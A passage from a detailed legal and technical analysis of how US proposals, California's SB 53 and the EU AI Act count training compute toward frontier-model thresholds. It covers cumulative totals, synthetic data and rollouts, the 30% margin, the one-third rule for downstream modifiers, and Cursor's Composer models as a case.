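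The bill also uses the definition to trigger new transparency reports, and it works better there. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial, giving companies a common standard that California lacks. But a definition based on deployment could miss a version that behaves very differently after a large round of reinforcement learning if it reaches customers in the same way as before.

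The July bill also changed the test for who counts as a developer. It covered an entity that had trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that met the threshold, and it dropped California's reference to what "the person has used, or intends to use". That made it easier to argue that a company fine-tuning someone else's model was covered. The sponsors' summary is broader, describing a frontier developer as any entity that has trained "such a model", with no separate test of the entity's own compute. The heavier duties applied only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, so the bank would probably have been exempt from most of them.

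Officials could have raised the bill's 10²⁶ threshold but not lowered it. They were supposed to account for better algorithms, but those are mainly a reason to lower a threshold.

Counting as a frontier model would have had larger consequences than it does in California. The Commerce Department could have suspended a frontier model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying would have carried fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would not have been subject to such an order, but one more round of reinforcement learning could have put it over the threshold.

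Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. None of them would displace stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have overridden much of SB 53. California could therefore keep its own way of counting compute even if one of them passed.

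Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A running total would have a greater effect under a licensing system than it has in California. The developer in the example could sell the round 2 version without approval but would need the government's permission to release round 3. It might respond by stopping just short of the threshold, or by training a new model on the old one's outputs if the law didn't count the compute used to train the old model.

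The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, promises safety requirements for frontier AI but gives no compute threshold. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow, or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit. A limit on growth would have to apply to what a company adds during a given period. SB 53's total doesn't measure that, because it combines a model's compute from every year since pretraining.

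## The EU's total for a provider's own model

The EU AI Act also uses a running total, but it is broader than SB 53's because it clearly includes the compute a company uses to generate training data as well as the compute it uses to train on that data. The European Commission explains how to calculate the total in an annex to its 2025 guidelines for providers, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU under their own name.

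### Article 51 and recital 111

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, such as risks to public health or security. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

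Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. Because the amount is cumulative, the provider cannot compare each training run with the threshold separately.

Article 51 doesn't list which activities count toward the total, but recital 111 includes those "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law, help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own.

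### One model from pretraining onward

To add up a model's compute, a provider has to know which training belongs to that model. Developers merge models, compress them and train them on each other's outputs, so the Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, and it therefore defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that gives it its general abilities. Any further development by the provider, or by someone working for it, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. A different rule applies when another company modifies the model.

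Scaled down to a tenth of its size, the earlier example of four rounds of reinforcement learning has 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²³ FLOP per round, so the total passes 10²⁵ in the third round. In California, the equivalent crossing would make the round 3 version a frontier model but leave the earlier versions uncovered. Under the Commission's guidelines, all the versions are one model, which now has systemic risk. The provider's duties presumably extend to the round 2 version if customers still use it.

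The two rules may also differ for products built separately from the same original model. Suppose the provider instead makes one version for programming and another for medicine, using 8 × 10²³ FLOP on each. Under SB 53's method, each has its own total of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two versions are one model, as the lifecycle rule suggests, their total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The provider could reply that training the programming version contributed nothing to the medical one. The guidelines don't address this case.

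The lifecycle rule also affects which deadline applies. According to the Commission, the August 2027 deadline for models on the market before August 2025 covers their entire lifecycle. Read literally, this gives a version released in 2026 the later deadline if it descends from a model that was on the market before August 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, GPT-5 would qualify. The Commission may not have intended this, since it would give some of the newest models two extra years.

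### The annex, item by item

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list impossible because training methods change too quickly, but it gives these examples:

| Use of compute | Counted? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
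| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider had to generate all the samples to select the best |
| Training models whose parameters the provider merges, averages or reuses | Yes | None |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be impossible to tell apart from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
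| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through the lessons people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None |

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) contains some likely reasons for the unexplained items. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's research service. One of them, Lennart Heim, had advised regulators a year earlier to count only pretraining. The new study recommends counting all computation that updates the final model's parameters, plus any that produces training material specific to the model's current state.

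Recomputed activations are the simplest case. To save memory, training software can delete activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this for the whole model raises the operations per token from about 6 × P to about 8 × P without improving the model. Chip time includes these extra operations, so a provider that estimates compute from it has to subtract them.

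Compute is harder to count when a provider reuses parameters from earlier models. If a provider trains four models from scratch with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and joins them as the starting point for one larger model, the annex appears to require the sum, 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the four, because joining models mostly uses abilities they already have. They admit that a provider could then hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones. The Commission's version prevents this, and it also stops a provider from resetting its total by starting a new pretraining run from an old model's parameters.

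The study argues that nobody can reliably measure how much of the compute used to train a reward model or distillation teacher ends up as ability in the new model. It would therefore count the compute used to run a teacher but not to train it. As Casper and colleagues noted, the Commission's draft counted the teacher's training compute. The final version does not.

The change matters a great deal for small models with large teachers. Suppose a provider trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher writes 5 trillion tokens, which the provider keeps private, and a new model with 50 billion parameters learns from them:

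Writing the tokens: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Learning from them: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The new model's total is 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold, even if it is nearly as good as its teacher.

The rules may still apply to the teacher even if the provider never sells it. Andrš (2026) warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, and generating another product's training data could qualify. The Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models, so it could argue that the small model is a later stage of the teacher's lifecycle.

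The Commission counts more of the compute used to generate synthetic data than its experts recommended. Erben and colleagues wanted to leave out most of it, because a company can reuse the same data for many models and an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a given text. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting it, and the Commission followed the recital. But the exception for public data applies no matter who published the data. A provider close to the threshold could therefore publish the text its models had written and stop counting the compute used to write it, although its rivals could then train on the text too.

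### Where rollouts fall

The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they fit the rule on synthetic data well, because the model generates text that isn't public and the provider trains on a selection of it. On that reading, the compute used to generate every rollout counts, including those the training software skips. A provider whose model learns from one rollout in ten would have to count the compute for all ten.

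Erben and colleagues would also count rollouts, because text tailored to one model's current abilities is much less useful for training another. They compare rollouts to the games that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, played against itself to learn. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

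Scoring the rollouts is less clear. The annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. Under the general rule this should probably count, since the model couldn't improve without the scores. For a provider near the threshold, it could decide the matter:

| Use of compute | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic text | 10²⁴ | Yes |
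| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, as synthetic data |
| Learning from one rollout in ten | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Running a reward model to score the rollouts | 10²⁴ | Probably |
| Training the reward model | 5 × 10²³ | No |
| Evaluations | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| Failed experiments | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |

This provider has used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP altogether. Its total for the threshold is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the scoring and 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP with it.

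A company might use its model's answers to paying customers as rollouts and train on one in a hundred of them. Read literally, the rule on discarded data would require the company to count the compute behind the other 99 as well, which is most of the compute used to run the product. The Commission's reason for counting discarded samples doesn't really apply here, because the company would have generated the answers anyway.

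### Two definitions of training compute

The broad total applies only to assessing systemic risk. For other models, the annex defines training compute as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. By that definition, the provider in the table has used 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because only pretraining and learning from the rollouts count.

The Commission requires providers to use the broad definition whenever they assess whether their model has systemic risk. Otherwise the rule would be circular, because a provider would need the total to know whether its model has systemic risk, and would need to know that to calculate the total. The narrow definition applies to the 10²³ test of whether a model is general-purpose, and it also affects the rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

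A model's official training compute therefore jumps when it crosses the threshold. The provider in the table would give a figure of about 6.6 × 10²⁴ just below the 10²⁵ threshold and more than 10²⁵ just above it, after almost no further training. The Commission doesn't explain why it chose two definitions. Perhaps it wanted to spare small providers from keeping records of all the data they generate and throw away.

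### "Prior to deployment"

Recital 111 refers to improvements made "prior to deployment", while the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Suppose the provider in the table released its model after pretraining and did all the reinforcement learning later. If the recital excludes compute used after deployment, the total stays at 7 × 10²⁴. On the Commission's reading, the reinforcement learning adds to the total, which may pass 10²⁵.

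The Commission's reading seems stronger. Article 51(2) has no cutoff date, and it takes precedence over the recital. The recital also describes what the total "includes", so its list needn't be complete. The drafters may have added "prior to deployment" mainly to exclude compute used to answer customers, which isn't training. One could also argue that each new version is deployed separately, after its own training, but this fits badly with the Commission's view that all the versions are the same model.

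A provider facing a fine could still argue that the count stops at deployment. The recital is the Act's most direct explanation of what to count, and stopping there would give companies a final total on the day of release. Only the Court of Justice could settle the dispute.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. The second condition usually comes first. According to recital 112, training takes so much planning that companies can know in advance whether a model will cross. The Commission therefore expects this sequence:

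1. Before the large pretraining run starts, the provider estimates the cumulative compute it will use, including later stages.
2. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, it notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, it keeps track of its actual and planned compute for as long as the model's lifecycle lasts, and notifies the Commission once a crossing becomes reasonably likely.

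In the example with four rounds, a provider that planned them all from the start would have to notify before pretraining. If it decided on each round separately, the two weeks would begin when it decided on the third, even if that round was a month away.

Erben and colleagues considered several times for the notice and preferred the last days or weeks before pretraining, when the company has committed its chips. An estimate made three to twelve months before training, while the company is still planning its computing clusters, is very uncertain. The figure is exact after training, but by then it is too late to prevent anything. They also warned that a company that trains its model continuously has no such moment before pretraining, and suggested that its duty begin when it commits to a training program that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

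The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and how the provider calculated it. Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. California has no comparable requirement. If a provider in the EU fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

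### The 30% margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the provider in the table reports 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true amount could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵. An estimate puts a model clearly below the threshold only if it is under about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and clearly above it only if it is over about 1.4 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't explain what a provider should do if its estimate falls between those figures. The legal test concerns the compute actually used, so a provider with an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ would be taking a risk if it didn't notify.

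The choice of method can change an estimate by more than the allowed margin. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based estimates with estimates based on the model's design for 23 models, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If one method gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.2 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission requires only one estimate, so a provider that prefers the first method in good faith can report a figure below the threshold. The provider must document its assumptions, which the Commission can then check.

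### Contesting the classification

A provider that crosses the threshold can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, has no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet. The Commission also recommends including details such as the model's size, training data and methods. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the burden of proof is on the provider.

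The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a better chance of avoiding the systemic-risk classification than one at 8 × 10²⁵, and its chance improves as other companies' models become more capable. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument against classification. In its view, a dangerous model with good protections still has systemic risk, which its provider must manage.

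Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and give the provider a chance to respond. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A large round of reinforcement learning would probably count as a substantial change, since it could turn an ordinary model into one of the most advanced.

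The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power lets the Commission cover some models that the compute total misses, such as a small model distilled from a large one.

### Whether to raise the threshold

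The Act's drafters settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. By April 2026, tens more models were likely to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it hadn't committed to doing so. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In its published FAQ, the Commission states that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary".

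Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, to be reviewed twice a year. They thought the threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ would include older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They also considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute, but this would make it harder for companies to plan.

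The Commission's limited staff is another argument for a higher threshold. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For each model above the threshold, the Commission has to read a notice and may have to decide a contested classification.

The case for a 10²⁶ threshold has weakened since the experts made it. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this threshold could remove the presumption from several of the world's most capable models, although Anthropic may not count compute exactly as the EU does. The Commission would then have to designate them one by one. Better algorithms are also a reason for a lower threshold, as Erben and colleagues acknowledged. With the threshold at 10²⁵, providers of older and weaker models have to spend time contesting their classification, but the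 strongest models are covered by default.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have changed the threshold or the counting rules. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the original text in May, and the Commission seems to have announced no fines under this part of the Act since August. Its recent public activity has been preparatory. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been asking experts how to run "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

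## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify another's model

Under the EU guidelines, any further training by a model's own provider counts as part of the same model. An outside company that trains the model further becomes the provider of the resulting model if it changes the original enough. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the change is large enough if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

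### When a modifier becomes a provider

No article of the AI Act sets out how much a company must modify a general-purpose model to make it a new one. Recital 97 mentions only that companies may modify or fine-tune these models "into new models". The Commission borrowed a principle from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, purpose or type. A downstream modifier therefore becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

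The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, so the Commission could find a significant change below it or none above it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, criticizes the test of significance as unspecific. Most companies will probably still rely on the one-third figure.

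To use it, a modifier needs to know how much compute the original model took. If it can't be expected to know this and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model in July 2026, so the fallback figures are:

| Original model | Fallback limit | Duties of a modifier above the limit |
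|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Document the modification; adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary for the new training data; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| Systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |

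The duties are the same when the modifier knows how much compute was used to train the original model and uses more than a third of that amount to modify it. In the second row, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk because the original did.

The fallback limits are strict. A model normally has systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fallback of a third of 10²⁵ is about the lowest limit that could apply to such a model. For example, a company might add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a closed model that took 5 × 10²⁵. That is 10% of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider if it knows the original total. If it can't find out the total, it exceeds the fallback limit and takes on all the duties in the second row. The difference can be much larger for ordinary models. If the original took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the true limit is about 100 times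 the fallback.

### Who counts as a separate modifier

The rule applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. If a provider hires a contractor to add 40% more compute to its model, the result is still the provider's model. But an independent company that does the same work and releases the result becomes a provider itself.

The draft guidelines applied the limit for creating a new model to both groups, but the final version applies it only to downstream companies, according to Orrick's comparison of the two.

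The modifier is hard to identify when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, which lets the customer's software use a model on the provider's computers. The customer supplies the data and chooses the settings, while the provider runs the training and keeps the parameters. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor. That suggests the provider is the modifier, in which case the compute would presumably count toward the provider's total.

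Contracts also matter because, according to the European Commission's service desk for the AI Act, it depends on whose authority the model is trained under, and the company that runs the training may not be the one in charge of development.

The compliance deadline can also depend on who modifies the model. The Commission accepts that a provider's new release may inherit the August 2027 deadline for older models. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that if an outside company significantly changes one of these older models after 2 August 2025, the rules should apply to its version immediately.

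### The argument for a relative limit

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a fixed amount of new text takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, according to the 6 × P × D formula. A fixed limit would therefore apply to companies modifying large models after they had trained on much less text.

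With a relative limit, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × P × new tokens) ÷ (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

Suppose two models have 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, and each was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their training took 9 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limits are 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company modifying either model reaches its limit after fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens.

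This argument supports a limit that rises with the number of parameters, but the Commission's limit also rises with the amount of original training data. If the 100-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 5 trillion tokens, its limit would be 10²⁴ FLOP. A modification using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed that limit but not the limit for the 15-trillion-token version, although the two models are the same size. Perhaps a more thoroughly trained model takes more training to change, but the guidelines don't include that argument.

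Reinforcement learning fits the argument less well. Suppose a company takes the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and runs the long-rollout round from the earlier example, with a million programming problems, 16 attempts at each, and 300,000 tokens per attempt. If the model learns from every attempt, generation takes about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP and learning about 2.9 × 10²⁴. The problems, at about 500 tokens each, add only 5 × 10⁸ tokens of outside text.

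The total of 3.8 × 10²⁴ is 43% of the original compute, yet the company has added only a ten-thousandth of the text that ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the limit. The Commission's point about size still holds, since rollouts also take more compute on a larger model. But the Commission requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because it expects modifications above the limit to involve a lot of new data, and this one uses hardly any outside text.

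Whether this company has crossed the limit depends on which of the guidelines' two definitions of training compute applies. The original model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the narrow definition seems to apply. It counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The company's compute for learning is 32% of the original model's training compute, just under the one-third limit. If the original model had systemic risk, the compute used for generation would also count.

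Compute is also a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Epoch AI estimates that turning GPT-4o into o1 added less than 10% to the training compute, so an outside company that had done this would have been well below the one-third threshold.

### A combined total that no one may have to report

Suppose a provider trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 3.1 × 10²⁴, all of it spent directly on parameter updates so that there is no question about which compute counts. The addition is 32.6% of the original, so the second company is below the one-third limit. But the total is 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

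The original provider has little reason to notify the Commission. Its model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the service desk doesn't expect notices for such models unless the Commission has designated them. The second company wasn't working for the provider, so its training isn't part of the original model's lifecycle. The provider may not know the new version exists.

Only providers have to notify, and the second company can argue that it isn't one. The guidelines automatically presume systemic risk in a modified model only if the original had systemic risk and the modification exceeded the one-third threshold, but neither condition is met here.

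The guidelines' clause on reused parameters, however, counts the compute used to train those parameters toward the new model's total. The new version's total therefore seems to be 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whoever did the training. But the clause is about how to add up a model's compute and doesn't make anyone the model's provider.

If the second company had added 10²³ FLOP more, for 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of added training (33.7% of the original compute), it would have become a provider. It would have gone from having no duties as a model provider to having the full set, including the systemic-risk duties. It would also have had to include the original compute and report a total of 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

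With a single modifier, this gap exists only for original models between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that range, adding a third isn't enough to reach 10²⁵, and above it the original already has systemic risk. The combined total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10²⁵. But many companies in the gap couldn't be sure they were in it. If both figures in the example have the 30% error that the guidelines allow, the true share could be from about 18% to 61%.

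The second company should probably notify. The one-third figure is only indicative, and moving a model above the systemic-risk threshold is arguably a significant change in systemic risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also reads the Act's definition of a provider, together with recital 97, as support for treating companies that release modified models as providers.

A company that stayed silent would still have a good defence, because the European Commission states in its published FAQ that companies that modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission could designate the new version as having systemic risk, but the duties that follow from designation also fall on a provider, so it would still have to decide who the provider was.

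### The rule in the April 2025 draft

An earlier version of the guidelines would have closed this gap. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, proposed fixed limits. A modifier would have taken on the ordinary duties above roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² threshold then proposed for general-purpose models, and the systemic-risk duties above roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model had systemic risk.

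Under the draft, a company modifying a model without systemic risk would also have added its own compute to the original's and compared the total with 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if it knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, so its provider's work couldn't cover the risks of the modified version.

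| Original compute | Added compute | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²² | Provider with ordinary duties | Not a provider |
| 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Provider with systemic-risk duties, if it should know the original total | Not a provider by the one-third test |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider, if it knows the original total |
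| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Provider with systemic-risk duties |

The final guidelines are much more lenient. For the 9.5 × 10²⁴ model, the limit for ordinary duties rose nearly a thousandfold. The guidelines give no reason for dropping the sum rule, but the rule had a flaw. A company that added just 2 × 10²² FLOP to a model trained with 9.99 × 10²⁴ would have crossed 10²⁵ and taken on the Act's heaviest duties for a 0.2% increase in compute. The Commission could have avoided this by combining the sum rule with a minimum addition, such as 10% of the original compute.

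### Criticism of the one-third limit

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, law professor Philipp Hacker and operations management professor Matthias Holweg praise the sum rule because it stops companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development among several firms. They were commenting on the draft, but the limit they describe, a third of the original model's compute, matches the final version.

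They consider compute useful as a bright line but insufficient on its own. They write that a third may seem too high because very few modifications would reach it. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot.

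*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises similar objections to limits based on the size of a modification. Any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, companies can stop just below it, and such limits miss fine-tuning that uses little compute but removes a model's safeguards.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit and add "consequence scanning", a short structured check for serious harms that a modification might cause. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the limit or if the scan revealed major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They reject a stricter rule that would make companies thoroughly test every fine-tuned model to show that its risks hadn't changed, because they think it would be too burdensome for many companies.

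The Commission answers that a high limit lets most companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third limit will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and that its risk assessment should account for attempts to remove safeguards using little compute. That division of responsibility is reasonable when the original model has systemic risk, but it doesn't help with a model trained on just under 10²⁵ FLOP, whose provider doesn't have to make such an assessment.

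Consequence scanning would catch some of these cases, but unlike the compute limit, it would rely on a company that wants to avoid becoming a provider to judge whether its own modification carries major risks.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, raises the more practical objection that the guidelines don't specify who must keep a modified model compliant when the modification is below a third. The firm thinks they imply that the original provider must, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so the provider may lack the information it needs to update its documentation.

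Orrick suggests dealing with this by contract. A provider could require customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. This is harder for open models, because a provider whose licence restricts modification may lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions but, Orrick notes, hasn't defined which terms qualify.

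### Cursor's Composer models

When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it thought that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later Cursor released Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor hadn't disclosed the base model at launch. Digital Applied quotes Cursor employee Lee Robinson as writing that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. By that figure, Cursor added about three times the compute used for the base model, which is nine times the one-third threshold.

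Composer 2.5 is further above the one-third limit. If 85% of its compute is Cursor's, the company added more than five times the original model's compute, or about 17 times the limit. How Cursor calculated that percentage is unlikely to change the result. If learning made up only 13% of Cursor's operations, the lowest share in the earlier examples, it would equal about 74% of the base model's compute, which is still above the limit.

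Cursor's own share of the compute was 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the earlier rough estimate, which is above the systemic-risk threshold even without Moonshot's share. If Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, the company should have notified the Commission.

The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text, which makes it harder for Cursor to argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. They dropped an example from the April 2025 draft under which a model trained only on code could have been exempt. Hacker and Holweg thought that exemption was a mistake, because software is used in every sector from finance to defence. Composer also started from a general model, so it may have kept many abilities unrelated to programming.

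Cursor also seems to qualify as an independent modifier. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces a Moonshot statement describing Cursor's continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" on Kimi K2.5. Cursor used another company's platform, Fireworks, under a commercial partnership. Fireworks may have held the parameters on its machines, but Cursor appears to have directed the training, and it sells the result under its own name.

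Neither Cursor nor the Commission seems to have announced whether Cursor notified the Commission. The Commission may have looked into the model without opening a public case. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

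## Four cases under every rule

Four invented cases make the rules easier to compare:

- **Case 1:** A developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.
- **Case 2:** A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP receives ten updates of 2 × 10²⁵ each, which doubles its total. In one version the original developer does the updates, and in the other a different company does.
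- **Case 3:** A company adds 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to another firm's open model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶. The addition is 37.5% of the original.
- **Case 4:** A company trains a small model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a larger model's private outputs. Generating the outputs took 2 × 10²⁴, and training the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶.

We assume that the companies are American and sell their models in California and the EU, and that every operation spent on training counts toward the thresholds. We also assume that all four rules are in force, although BIS never finalized its reporting rule and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. For SB 1047's dollar tests, we assume that chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% utilization, so 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million.

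"Disputed" marks an outcome that depends on how one reads the rule.

| Case | Proposed US reporting rule | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disputed: report only if both stages are one run | Disputed: probably a covered model | Frontier model; the developer has duties | Systemic risk |
| 2, original developer | Report on the original run. Disputed: notices for the updates | Covered throughout. Disputed: whether some updates create new covered models | Frontier model throughout. Disputed: which updates need a new report | Systemic risk throughout; still the same model |
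| 2, another company | Disputed: report from the sixth update, or never | Disputed: company responsible from the second update, or never | Disputed: company has duties from the first update, or from the sixth | Disputed: company is a provider from the fourth update, or never |
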